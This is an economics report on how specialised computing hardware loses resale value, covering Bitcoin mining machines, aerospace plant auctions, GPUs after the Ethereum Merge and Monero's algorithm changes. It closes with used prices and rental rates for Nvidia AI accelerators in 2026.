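By December 2025 new machines were cheaper than used ones had been in 2022. TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Slashes Bitcoin ASIC Prices as Weak Hashprice Pressures Hardware Market* describes a price list that Bitmain sent to customers, which offered two water-cooled S19 models at $3 per TH/s and a third, which uses 19 J/TH, at $4. Machines from the newer S21 series cost $7 to $8. Per TH/s, the $4 machine was about 97 percent cheaper than the best machines of May 2021 and used at most half as much electricity as the least efficient of them. These were discounts on unsold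 stock, and water-cooled machines need special equipment, so ordinary air-cooled machines may have kept somewhat more of their value. Bitmain opened an auction of one air-cooled model, the S19K Pro, at $5.50 per TH/s in November 2025.

Income has fallen a lot since then. The next table draws on two issues of TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2024 and 2025), Harper, Dorey and colleagues in the *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (2026), EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day* (2026), and Belov.

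| Date | Hashprice (dollars per PH/s per day) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 60 | TheEnergyMag |
| November 2025 | About 42 | TheEnergyMag |
| March 2026 (average) | 31.27 | Harper and colleagues |
| Week to 2 November 2026 | 33.10 | EconoTimes |
| 29 November 2026 | 25.93 | Belov |
| 6 December 2026 | 19.04 | Belov |

Bitmain's S21 XP, a recent model, runs at 270 TH/s and draws 3,645 watts. Belov calculates that at the 6 December hashprice it earned $5.14 a day and used $4.37 of electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which left 77 cents. The older S19K Pro earned $2.28 and used $3.31 of electricity, so running it lost $1.03 a day.

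A margin of 77 cents a day comes to about $1.04 a year for each TH/s. A buyer who paid $7 per TH/s for an S21 XP would need almost seven years to recover that, even if income never fell again. With power at 3.5 cents per kWh, it would take about two and a half years. Resale prices in December 2026 are therefore probably well below those of a year earlier, except where buyers are betting on a recovery.

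### Coin price and power bills

Machine prices fell from 2021 to 2022 by close to the same proportion as the income left after paying for electricity. Over that period, Bitcoin's price fell from about $57,000 to about $17,000, and the network's speed rose by roughly half. Together these changes cut the daily income from one TH/s by about 80 percent, from around 30 cents to 6 cents. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that needs 30 J/TH uses 3.6 cents of electricity a day for each TH/s. The owner's daily margin per TH/s therefore fell from 26.4 cents to 2.4 cents, a drop of 91 percent, while the price of the most efficient machines fell 87 percent.

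The same thing happened between 29 November and 6 December 2026, when hashprice fell by 27 percent and the S21 XP's margin fell by 71 percent, from $2.63 to $0.77 a day.

A fall in the price of what a machine produces would hurt the owner of any machine, including an AI chip rented out by the hour. Mining is an extreme case because the product is a volatile currency and electricity takes up so much of the income. Electricity is only a small part of the cost of owning and running a B200 GPU, so its owner would keep running it even if rental income fell to a small fraction of today's level.

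### A fixed payout and more machines to share it

Bitcoin cost a little over $100,000 in both early December 2024 and early November 2025, but hashprice fell from $60 to $42 between those dates. The number of new coins per block had not changed, so nearly all of this 30 percent fall must have come from miners adding machines, which left each machine with a smaller share of the same coins.

This cause is specific to mining. Extra mining machines don't produce extra coins, so each machine a miner adds takes income from the other miners. In most industries, extra machines produce more goods, and customers may buy more as the price falls.

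Difficulty also adjusts downwards when miners leave, which helps those who stay. It fell by 19.9 percent between November 2025 and late July 2026, from about 156 trillion to 126 trillion, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). At a given coin price, that raised the income of every remaining machine by about 25 percent. But by 29 October 2026 difficulty was back at 148 trillion, and much of that gain had gone. Idle machines limit any recovery in mining income because their owners can switch them on again as soon as mining is profitable.

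Belov reports that the next adjustment will probably cut difficulty by 6.59 percent. If the coin price stayed the same, this would raise hashprice from $19.04 to about $20.40. The S21 XP would then earn $1.13 a day after electricity, but the S19K Pro would still lose 87 cents a day.

### Halvings

About every four years, the Bitcoin software halves the number of new coins per block. The last halving, in April 2024, cut the reward from 6.25 coins to 3.125. D-Central's *The State of Bitcoin Mining, H1 2026* (2026) projects the next one for around April 2028. In December 2024, TheEnergyMag noted that hashprice was still well below its level before the halving, although Bitcoin had just passed $100,000 for the first time.

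A halving takes away more than half of an owner's margin, because the electricity bill stays the same. At a hashprice of $60, the S21 XP would earn $16.20 a day, leaving $11.83 after electricity. If the income halved, $3.73 would be left, or 68 percent less. No other kind of computing hardware has a scheduled cut in income. But everyone knows roughly when a halving will come, so sensible buyers should pay less for a machine well before the date. Halvings are therefore a good explanation for low prices late in each four-year cycle, but they don't explain sudden crashes well. There was no halving between May 2021 and December 2022, for example.

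### Better machines

D-Central, which sells mining hardware, estimates that the efficiency of the best machines roughly doubled in four years. A new machine can run profitably at a hashprice at which an old one loses money. At a hashprice of $19.04, the S21 XP covers its electricity if power costs less than about 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the older S19K Pro needs power below about 3.5 cents. As miners install more machines like the S21 XP, difficulty rises and the S19K Pro needs even cheaper power to break even.

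Yaish and Zohar calculate that, in some periods, a one-month delay in delivery cut the value of a new machine by 30 percent. The buyer loses the first month of mining, which is usually the most profitable because the network is smallest then.

GPUs also lose value when newer models come out, but their owners can look for work that doesn't need the newest chip. Someone with an old mining machine needs cheaper electricity instead.

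### Forced sales and better uses for the power

Many miners had to sell machines at the same time in 2022, because Bitcoin's price was falling while they still had debts to pay. Some went bankrupt, and some sold machines to raise cash. The natural buyers were other miners, who were short of money for the same reason. But ForkLog names two companies that had cash to spend, CleanSpark and Crusoe, and FXStreet reports that Russian miners with cheap power were also buying.

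Any industry that borrows heavily can have forced sales, but they are worse when every possible buyer is in the same business. When Ethereum ended mining in 2022, its miners could at least offer their GPUs to people outside the industry.

More recently, miners have retired machines because AI companies will pay more for the power. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) reports that the listed miners it follows cut their mining speed by 15 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 10 percent for the whole network. They sent much of the power to AI instead. D-Central points out that a company converting a mining site can reuse the substation, cooling and buildings, but has to resell or scrap the SHA-256 machines. This adds to the supply of used machines while fewer miners want them.

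The option model covers this case if the power cost means what the electricity could earn elsewhere, not just what the owner pays for it. In 2022, Stronghold, an American miner that generates its own power, expected $72 million of revenue over six months if it kept mining, and $63 million if it unplugged most of its machines and sold more electricity to the grid, according to Fortune (2022). Its operating costs would be much lower if it sold the electricity, so it unplugged 26,000 machines.

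### Who bore the losses

The machines' owners took the first loss. IREN, a miner that is replacing its machines with GPUs, recorded $140.4 million in write-downs, mostly on retired mining hardware, according to Smid's *The 2026 Hashrate Contraction*. IREN still owned its land and power connections, which Smid considers more valuable than the machines. Investors seem to agree, since a group of mining shares rose by 56 percent in early 2026 while Bitcoin fell by 17 percent, according to ChinaTechNews.

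Miners can keep running their machines while losing money overall. Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025) reports that in December 2025 total costs, including overheads and financing, exceeded revenue for most listed miners. Switching off would not have recovered the price of the machines or paid the interest, so a machine that earned enough to cover its electricity bill was still worth running.

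Lenders that had accepted the machines as security lost money. IREN, then called Iris Energy, disclosed in November 2022 that two of its subsidiaries could not keep up payments on about $108 million of loans. The security was machines with a combined speed of about 3.6 million TH/s, so the debt came to $30 per TH/s. At the $18 per TH/s that Foundry reported for completed deals, the machines would have sold for about $65 million, or 40 percent less than the debt. The lender had no claim on the parent company, which could give up the machines and keep its sites.

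A mining machine is poor security for a loan because its value falls at the same time as the borrower's ability to pay. Suppose a lender advanced 60 percent of the price of a machine bought at the May 2021 peak, or about $72 per TH/s, and the borrower repaid half on schedule before defaulting in December 2022. The lender was then owed $36 per TH/s and held a machine worth $15.71 per TH/s, before the cost of collecting and selling it. Stronghold's lenders at least had a borrower with electricity to sell, and Fortune reports that the company had cut its debt sharply by August 2022.

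Manufacturers suffer when their unsold stock loses value. TheEnergyMag reports that by November 2025 Bitmain was relying heavily on sales priced in bitcoin to keep orders coming. A manufacturer that keeps the coins takes on part of its customers' risk, because its revenue falls with the coin's price.

Bitmain also offered to house and run the machines it sold, at 5.5 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour plus a fee of 0.3 cents. At the lowest total rate of 5.8 cents, the machine that Bitmain sold for $4 per TH/s uses about 2.6 cents of electricity a day for each TH/s. At the average hashprice of March 2026, it would have earned about $1.76 per TH/s a year after electricity, so recovering the purchase price would have taken more than two years. At the hashprice of 6 December 2026, it would lose money every day, so it would not be worth buying even at $4 per TH/s.

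### How long mining machines last

De Vries and Stoll, in *Bitcoin's growing e-waste problem* (2021), estimated that a mining machine has an average life of 1.29 years. Their estimate depends mainly on when machines stop being profitable, since the electronics can work for much longer. Yaish and Zohar assume a life of two years, but add that growth in the network tends to eliminate profits sooner.

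The S9 is an exception. Miners could buy one by July 2016, and five years later, after China banned mining, a used one still sold for $228 to $408. Yaish and Zohar cite estimates that the S9 once supplied about a third of the network's active speed. Owners with cheap power kept theirs running, and others could restart stored machines when Bitcoin's price rose.

How long a machine stays useful therefore varies widely. A machine that is worthless to a miner who pays 6 cents per kilowatt-hour may have years of use left for one who pays 3 cents, and a rise in Bitcoin's price can make it profitable again for both. An average of 1.29 years seems too short for a successful model like the S9, but may be about right for a machine bought near a price peak by someone with expensive electricity.

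## Do machines with other uses keep more of their value?

Machines with other uses usually keep more of their value because, when one industry is in trouble, buyers from other industries stop the price from falling as far. When an aerospace company closed a plant in the 1990s, its forklifts kept about three and a half times as much of their value as its most specialised machines. The end of Ethereum mining in 2022 suggests the same is true of computer hardware, although reliable sale prices exist only for the GPUs.

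### Why specialised machines sell cheaply in a downturn

The buyer who can earn most from a specialised machine is usually another company in the same industry. Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, argue that this makes the machine hard to sell in a downturn, because those companies run short of money at the same time as its owner. It then sells for less than it is worth in its best use.

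Suppose a machine will earn its owner $100,000 over the rest of its life, but a company in another industry could earn only $30,000 with it. In good times, companies in the industry bid the price up to about $100,000. In a downturn, the expected earnings fall to $70,000, and a competitor with cash would pay close to that. But if every competitor is in debt and none can raise more than $20,000, the seller has to accept about $30,000 from an outsider. The fall in earnings cost the seller $30,000, and competitors' lack of cash cost another $40,000.

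If outsiders could earn $90,000 with the machine, the seller would get about $90,000 even in the downturn, however little money competitors had. Other uses are therefore worth most to an owner when the industry is doing badly.

In the same example, a lender who advanced $60,000 against the specialised machine gets everything back if a competitor can afford to buy the machine, but only half if none can. *Asset Redeployability, Liquidation Value* (2021) adds that the discount grows when competitors carry more debt, so a careful lender has to consider how much the whole industry has borrowed.

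An outside investor could limit the discount by buying the machine cheaply and holding it until the industry recovers. That can work for aircraft, which last for decades, but it is much riskier for a chip because newer chips may outperform it by the time demand returns.

### What closed aerospace plants recovered

In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) measured these losses at three large aerospace plants in southern California that closed after the Cold War. They recorded the price and buyer of more than 20,000 lots, which sold for $18.7 million in total. For 127 of the more expensive pieces, all from one plant, they also knew the company's original purchase price and date.

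They scaled each original price up for inflation to estimate what a replacement would cost, and then subtracted normal wear, which averaged about 5 percent a year. Any remaining gap between that figure and the sale price is a loss from having to resell the machine. Their model is:

sale price = constant + (1 − discount) × replacement cost after wear

On average, the company recovered 28 cents for each dollar of replacement cost, adjusted for wear. The next table shows the estimated discount for each kind of equipment and what a new $100,000 machine would sell for if its owner had to resell it at once.

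| Equipment | Discount beyond normal wear | Resale price of a new $100,000 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Forklifts and loaders | 42% | $59,000 |
| Machine tools | 63% | $38,000 |
| Measuring instruments | 63% | $38,000 |
| Miscellaneous | 69% | $32,000 |
| Profilers | 84% | $17,000 |

Profilers are machines at least 75 feet long that cut large sections of wing and fuselage, and few other industries need them, while forklifts are useful almost anywhere. The sample contained only seven profilers and six forklifts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the two is too large to be due to chance.

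Even the forklifts lost two-fifths of their value, partly because finding the right buyer for used equipment takes time and money, and partly because a new owner pays only for the features it needs. Ramey and Shapiro describe a wind tunnel that could produce winds of 270 miles per hour. Its new owner rented it to architects and bicycle helmet designers, who mostly needed low speeds and would not pay extra for high ones.

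Other aerospace companies bought 24 percent of the equipment by value, although they accounted for less than 1 percent of American spending on new equipment. They also paid about 40 percent more than outsiders for comparable items. This fits the theory that specialised machines are worth more inside the industry, but it shows that some industry buyers still had money during a severe downturn.

Sellers needed time to find aerospace buyers. A company with plenty of cash spent four months selling one plant's equipment privately before it held an auction, and 32 percent of its sales by value went to aerospace buyers. A heavily indebted company sold all of another plant's equipment at auction, and only 4.6 percent of its sales went to aerospace buyers. Two plants are a small sample, but the equipment was similar, so the sellers' finances are a plausible explanation for the difference.

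Poor quality probably doesn't explain the low prices, since the plants sold everything they owned and had maintained it well. Obsolescence doesn't explain them either, because machine tools had changed little. AI chips would also lose value to obsolescence, so the aerospace discounts don't predict how much they would lose. Auctioneers also told Ramey and Shapiro that aerospace equipment was among the easiest to sell to other industries, rating it 10 out of 10, compared with 2 for steelmaking equipment.

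Airliners show that a machine with a single use can still hold its value. At Ramey and Shapiro's request, the economist Todd Pulvino fitted a similar model to 391 sales of used aircraft between 1978 and 1991. The discount beyond normal wear was about 3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Air travel was growing in those years, so airlines could sell aircraft to other airlines. A specialised machine's value therefore depends on one industry, and the large losses come when that industry contracts.

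### GPU prices when Ethereum mining ended

Until September 2022, Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, paid miners to add blocks to its chain. Its mining procedure, Ethash, needed a lot of fast memory, which GPUs already had. Specialised machines were more efficient than GPUs, but the difference was small enough that miners used both.

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum replaced miners with people who lock up their own coins. This change, known as the Merge, removed the main source of income for about 20 million GPUs. Most GPUs could then earn less than 50 cents a day from other coins, according to Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*.

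GPU owners could also sell to gamers. Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) gives average sale prices for three Nvidia models that both miners and gamers wanted.

| Period | RTX 3080 | RTX 3080 Ti | RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | $1,783 | $1,992 | $2,918 |
| June 2022 | $728 | $956 | $1,098 |
| August 2022 | $665 | $836 | $957 |
| 1 to 14 September 2022 | $609 | $766 | $897 |
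| December 2022 | $616 | $846 | $867 |
| January 2023 | $588 | $768 | $817 |

By August 2022 the three models had lost 58 to 67 percent of their December price. They lost only another 8 to 15 percent between August and January, a period that includes the Merge.

After the Merge, daily eBay sales of the RTX 3080 more than doubled, but the average price fell by only about 5 percent. Tom's Hardware reports that eBay users bought 1,520 of the cards in September at an average of $585. Only 402 of those sales came in the first two weeks, and the other 1,118 must have averaged about $576. This comparison assumes that Tom's Hardware counted sales the same way in both periods.

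GPU prices fell less than forecasters had expected. In *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, Harper estimated that Ethereum miners' GPUs were worth $7.2 billion, or about 30 percent of the annual GPU market, and that only about 16 percent of the mining equipment could move to other coins. Harper expected prices to fall by 15 percent by the end of 2022 in the best case and by 50 percent in the worst. Between August and December, the price of the RTX 3080 fell by 7 percent and that of the RTX 3090 by 9 percent, while the price of the RTX 3080 Ti rose slightly.

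Some older models did much worse. The average price of AMD's RX 5700 XT, which had been popular with miners, fell by 26 percent from August to September, to $206, while the price of Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti fell by 6 percent. Mining had probably supported the AMD model's price more. Gamers still paid about $200 for the three-year-old AMD card, though it could no longer earn much from mining.

GPU prices in China may have fallen faster. In *Ethereum Merge pushes GPU prices in China to 'lowest level'*, a Shanghai merchant told Cao that the price of an RTX 3080 had dropped 38 percent in three months, from about 8,000 yuan to 5,000 yuan. Another merchant said cheaper versions had dropped by 1,000 to 2,000 yuan over two months. These are shopkeepers' accounts, and the pandemic was also keeping customers away.

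### What is known about specialised Ethereum machines

Bitmain began selling the Antminer E9, its specialised Ethereum machine, in July 2022, about ten weeks before the Merge. According to The Block's *Sales of Bitmain's new Ethereum ASIC miner to begin Wednesday* (2022), it made 2.4 billion guesses a second (2.4 GH/s), as many as 25 RTX 3080s. It cost $9,999, according to HotHardware's *Crypto Has Crashed But Bitmain Unveils A Miner*.

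At August's eBay prices, 25 RTX 3080s, which together mined as fast as one E9, would have cost about $16,600, or two-thirds more than the E9. The E9 also used less electricity, so a miner who expected Ethereum mining to continue had no reason to pay more for the GPUs. The GPUs cost more because gamers also wanted them, regardless of what happened to Ethereum.

After the Merge, the E9 could mine only coins that used Ethash or a close variant of it. The largest was Ethereum Classic, which split from Ethereum in 2016. Fortune's *Ethereum Classic sees double digit jump as merge begins* (2022) reports that the coin's price rose by as much as 28 percent as miners looked for another coin to mine. So many GPUs and specialised machines joined the network that each could earn only a small share of the coins. CryptoSlate's *Miners flee PoW tokens as token prices tank, GPU value flounders* reports that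 the network's mining speed peaked at 304 trillion guesses a second just after the Merge and then fell by almost half, while the coin lost 26 percent of its value. Owners of specialised machines had more reason than GPU owners to keep mining it, because their machines had few other uses.

Actual sale prices for the E9 after the Merge are very hard to find. Two undated copies of Kryptex's *Bitmain Antminer E9*, a page on a mining pool's website, list the machine at $1,200 and $2,800, which is 88 and 72 percent below the launch price. It may not have sold at either price. The $2,800 copy gives an estimated profit of $2.10 a day from Ethereum Classic, and the $1,200 copy gives 17 cents, so the machine's value apparently followed its income from that one coin. Competition also caused some of the fall. Million Miner, a hardware seller, describes Bitmain's newer E11 as 3.4 times more efficient.

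If those listings are roughly right, an E9 bought at launch lost $7,200 to $8,800 in value. Someone who bought 25 used RTX 3080s in August 2022 could have sold them in January 2023 for about $14,700, a loss of $1,900. The comparison is rough because the E9 listings may date from much later than January 2023, and the GPUs would also have been worth less by then.

### BIT Mining's accounts

Company accounts can partly make up for the missing sale prices. BIT Mining, a mining company listed in New York, planned to have Ethereum machines with a combined speed of 4,800 GH/s in place by the end of November 2021 (BIT Mining, 2021). In the third quarter of 2022, it earned about $6.4 million from Ethereum before the Merge (BIT Mining, 2022), or $84,000 a day. It then switched to Ethereum Classic, which brought in about $0.8 million in the fourth quarter (BIT Mining, 2023), or $8,700 a day.

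Daily income therefore fell by 90 percent, partly because the company was running fewer machines. It had about 2,800 GH/s on Ethereum Classic in November 2022 and 3,500 GH/s in February 2023. If its Ethereum fleet was 4,800 GH/s before the Merge, income per GH/s fell by more than 80 percent.

These figures suggest that an E9 would have made roughly $42 a day before the Merge and $6 to $7 afterwards. It uses 46 kilowatt-hours a day, which cost $2.30 at 5 cents each. A buyer who ran one from its launch until the Merge would have earned about $2,800 after electricity. Recovering the remaining $7,200 of the launch price by mining Ethereum Classic would have taken four to five and a half years, even if income never fell again. By this estimate, the E9 was worth far less than its launch price once Ethereum mining ended, which makes the Kryptex listings more believable.

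The company's write-downs are less useful because they are not broken down by coin. BIT Mining recorded $35.2 million of impairments on property and equipment in 2022, which it attributed to mining machines in Kazakhstan and the United States. An impairment is an accounting loss recorded when a company expects an asset to earn back less than its book value. Most of the loss came in the second half of the year, which fits the timing of the Merge, but the total also covers Bitcoin machines, some of which the company had switched off.

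BIT Mining rebuilt its mining income by buying different hardware. Its own mining revenue fell from $7.1 million to $1.9 million in the quarter after the Merge, then recovered to about $6 million a quarter, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Miner Dumped ETH After Merge in Favor of Dogecoin*. By February 2023 the company and its partners had built more than 5,000 machines for Dogecoin and Litecoin. Its Ethereum machines couldn't run the algorithm those coins use, whereas a GPU owner could switch to another coin by installing new software.

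### How much of the fall the Merge caused

People knew the Merge was coming, so comparing August with January misses some of its effect. Harper notes that GPU prices fell throughout the summer of 2022 even as Ethereum mining income recovered, and that many miners sold early. The further drop of 8 to 15 percent is therefore probably smaller than the full effect of the end of mining on GPU prices.

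The fall in graphics card prices since December 2021 greatly overstates the Merge's effect, because cryptocurrency prices were also collapsing. The RTX 3090 lost 24 percent in June 2022 alone, from $1,438 to $1,098, according to Tom's Hardware. New hardware also pushed prices down. TechSpot's *GPU Pricing Update* reports that shop prices for the RTX 3090 and 3090 Ti fell by over 20 percent in a month as Nvidia prepared to announce its next generation. Nvidia made the announcement five days after the Merge.

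Mining had also inflated GPU prices. Nvidia launched the RTX 3080 at $699 in September 2020, but shortages and demand from miners had raised its eBay price to $1,783 by December 2021. A year later it sold for $616. That was a 65 percent loss for someone who bought in December 2021, compared with 12 percent over more than two years for someone who paid the launch price. Wccftech's *Hours into the ETH Merge NVIDIA GeForce AMD Radeon graphics card prices* reports that the average price of new cards halved from $1,077 in the third quarter of 2021 to $529 in the second quarter of 2022, again before mining ended.

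Other uses therefore did not protect GPU owners when the mining boom ended, but they did keep prices from falling much below what gamers had been willing to pay before the boom. The next-best use supports a machine's resale price only up to what buyers will pay for that use, so someone who pays a large premium for one use can lose the whole premium when that use ends, however flexible the hardware is.

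Most of these influences affected specialised machines too, so the fairest test would compare them with GPUs over the same months. The GPU data are good, with thousands of recorded sales, but the data for specialised machines consist of one launch price, a few undated listings and one company's accounts. The few earlier prices do not show specialised machines losing value faster before the Merge. TechRadar's *Crypto mining rigs making a return is good news for PC gamers* gives $11,300 and $13,700 for an older rival, the Linzhi Phoenix, so the E9's $9,999 was only 12 to 27 percent lower. Specialised machines very likely lost more value than GPUs after the Merge, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

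Some GPUs later had another use, running small language models. The RTX 3090 has enough memory for this, at 24 gigabytes, and hobbyists and researchers have bought used ones to do it. It is unclear how many of the cards they bought had been used for mining. This demand came mostly after January 2023, so it does not explain why prices held up just after the Merge.

### Monero's algorithm changes

Monero's developers wanted people to mine the cryptocurrency with ordinary computers, because they feared that a few owners of specialised machines could come to control the network. In March 2018 Bitmain announced the Antminer X3, a machine specialised for Monero's mining algorithm. The developers changed the algorithm in April, and the X3 could no longer mine Monero.

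When Monero changed its mining algorithm, CPU and GPU owners only had to update their software. The X3's circuits were fixed, so its owners could mine only smaller coins that still used the old algorithm, including several that people had split off from Monero to preserve it. Monero's total mining speed fell sharply after the change, which suggests that specialised machines had been supplying much of it.

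Monero changed its algorithm again in October 2018 and March 2019, partly because its developers suspected that new specialised machines had appeared. In November 2019 it adopted RandomX, which makes miners run randomly generated programs. A CPU does this well, and a chip designed to do it better would have to resemble a CPU. RandomX also put GPUs at a disadvantage, but their owners could switch to mining Ethereum, which remained possible for almost three more years.

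The Merge ended Ethereum income for all miners, whereas Monero's changes in 2018 and early 2019 mainly affected miners with specialised machines. After each change, those machines could no longer earn any Monero. GPUs could still mine it, and each earned a larger share because many competitors had disappeared. Monero's price also fell over that period, but this cut every miner's income, so it can't explain why the two kinds of hardware fared so differently. As with the E9, there is no good record of what the specialised machines sold for afterwards.

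### Losing income and losing the task

In the option model of mining machines, even an unprofitable machine has some value, because its owner can wait in case income recovers. If the machine's task disappears, every option that depends on that task immediately becomes worthless.

Ether, Ethereum's coin, rose to a record price in August 2025, but an E9 could earn nothing from it. A similar rise in Bitcoin would have made a stored Bitcoin machine more valuable. The E9's remaining value came from Ethereum Classic and a few smaller coins.

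Owners also get less warning when someone else decides to end the task their machines perform. Ethereum's developers spent years discussing an end to mining, so miners could plan for it, even if many did not believe it would happen. Owners of Monero machines had weeks or months of warning. The threat of another change probably lowered the value of any new Monero machine before it was built, because a manufacturer could no longer assume that the chip would work long enough to repay its design cost.

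## Could the second-hand market for AI accelerators collapse?

The price of a used GPU could fall by half or more if AI companies stopped needing so much computing power. A collapse as deep as the one in mining machines is much less likely, because a rented H100 brings in about 20 times what its electricity costs. Chips that depend on one company's software are much less protected from such a collapse. In late 2026, used GPUs were still expensive, though rental prices had begun to slip.

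### What old chips sell for

Nvidia's A100 dates from 2020 and its H100 from 2022, while the B200 belongs to its newer Blackwell family. In August 2026, the GPU marketplace Stoa listed an A100 at $9,490, an H100 at $25,860 and a B200 at $43,860 on its website, *The market behind AI hardware*. Stoa trades new, refurbished and used chips and earns money from sales, so these prices may be somewhat high.

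Other sellers' prices for the H100 are similar. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives $25,000 to $35,000 for a single card in July, about what buyers paid in 2023. The B200 has apparently become more expensive. Stoa's price is 19 percent above the $37,000 that Epoch AI lists, and MPAK's *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (2026) reported in September that B200s were selling for more than at launch.

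Estimates for the A100 vary far more. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) put used ones at $2,800 to $4,500 in April, compared with $10,000–$15,000 for new ones in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* describes a dismantled cluster with 9,600 A100s. The $60 million works out to $6,250 per GPU, including the racks and 4,200 processors, but it is only an asking price.

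Part of the gap may be a real rise in prices during 2026. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price in China, reaching $82,000 by June. If such a server holds eight GPUs, the price per GPU rose from about $3,400 to $10,250, close to the gap between Standard Mobile Company's April price and Stoa's August price. But China's black market is cut off from the American market, so the match could be a coincidence. *What does a B300 cost?*, from the trader's newsletter computedesk, gives a simpler explanation for such wide ranges: buyers don't know what other buyers paid.

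The used market is also small. Standard Mobile Company, a reseller, values the GPUs that AI upgrades displaced in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in that much in about four days. Epoch AI counts about 2.7 million H100s and H200s for 2024 alone, and if owners tried to sell one in ten of them at Stoa's H100 price, buyers would have to spend $7 billion. Today's prices come from much smaller sales, so they are a poor guide to what a large owner would get in a quick sale.

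However, more buyers are appearing. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that a new marketplace had received requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. The requests came from start-ups, cloud companies and ordinary businesses, a wider range of buyers than mining machines had.

### What old chips rent for

Far more money goes into renting GPUs than into buying used ones. The cloud company CoreWeave alone had $2.58 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Rents are therefore a better sign than resale prices of what an old chip can earn.

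H100 rents fell steeply at first. Miller's *Understanding Nvidia's Upcoming Price Increase for H100 GPU Rentals* (2026) reports that they peaked at around $8 an hour and dropped to between $1 and $2 over 2024 and 2025. These figures are rough, but the low is consistent with better data from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers and found that a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025.

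H100 rents then rose by almost 40 percent in five months, although most observers had expected them to keep falling as the cheaper-to-run Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to AI agents, image and video generators, and open models, which needed more computing power than owners had available. Rising memory prices also made new servers more expensive, so some cloud companies delayed their orders.

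The table shows rents through 2026. It adds figures from Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing; EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026); and the price-index company Ornn. The Ornn figures come from reports by the investor Tunguz and SpaceX资讯's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026).

| Chip | Date | Rent per hour | Kind of price | Source |
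|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| H100 | March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| H100 | August 2026 | $3.38 | On-demand median | Akash Network |
| H100 | October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed deals | EconoTimes |
| H200 | November 2026 | $6.53 | Ornn index | SpaceX资讯 |
| B200 | Early March 2026 | $2.31 | Ornn index | Tunguz |
| B200 | April 2026 | $4.95 | Ornn index | Tunguz |
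| B200 | November 2026 | $9.07 | Ornn index | SpaceX资讯 |
| B300 | November 2026 | $10.87 | Ornn index | SpaceX资讯 |

An H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, which doesn't explain a rent more than twice as high. The indexes evidently track different kinds of deal, so prices can be meaningfully compared only within one index. Prices differed even for the same chip in mid-October, when EconoTimes found H100s advertised at a median of $3.53 while completed deals averaged $2.74.

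Rental prices for the oldest chips fell while prices for newer ones rose. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) groups posted prices by the age of the chip. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest group. The mix of chips on offer changed over that time, which could account for some of the difference. Still, a 40 percent fall during a shortage suggests that age eventually lowers a chip's rental price even when demand is strong.

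GPU rents began to fall in November 2026. By late November, Ornn's index showed rents below their peaks by 8.8 percent for the B200, 16 percent for the H200 and 24 percent for the B300. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* reports that SpaceX, which rents out much of its computing power, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the current market rent.

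SemiAnalysis attributes the price fall to new supply rather than weak demand, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). A programme run by Nvidia and its partners is adding more than 600 megawatts of capacity, SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts, and new American export rules have left about 300 megawatts without its foreign tenants. SemiAnalysis's rule of thumb is that 100 megawatts powers about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so the combined capacity could power almost 1.9 million of them. SpaceX will presumably keep some of its capacity for itself.

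There are also signs of weaker demand. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers know of start-ups quietly trying to sublet capacity they had committed to rent. But a B200 still rented for almost four times as much in late November as in March, so one bad month doesn't amount to a crash.

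### When an old chip stops being worth running

Like a mining machine, a GPU is worth running only while its income covers the cost of power, space and upkeep.

An H100 that customers rent 85 percent of the time at $2.74 an hour brings in an average of $2.33 an hour over the year. The chip draws 700 watts, and doubling that to allow for the rest of the server and the cooling gives 1.4 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs 11 cents an hour. If space, staff and repairs cost another 40 cents an hour, the owner keeps about $1.82 an hour, or $15,900 a year.

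| Rent per hour | Earned per year after running costs | Earned over three years |
|---|---|---|
| $2.74 | $15,900 | $47,800 |
| $1.70 | $8,200 | $24,500 |
| $1.00 | $3,000 | $8,900 |
| $0.60 | Nothing | Nothing |

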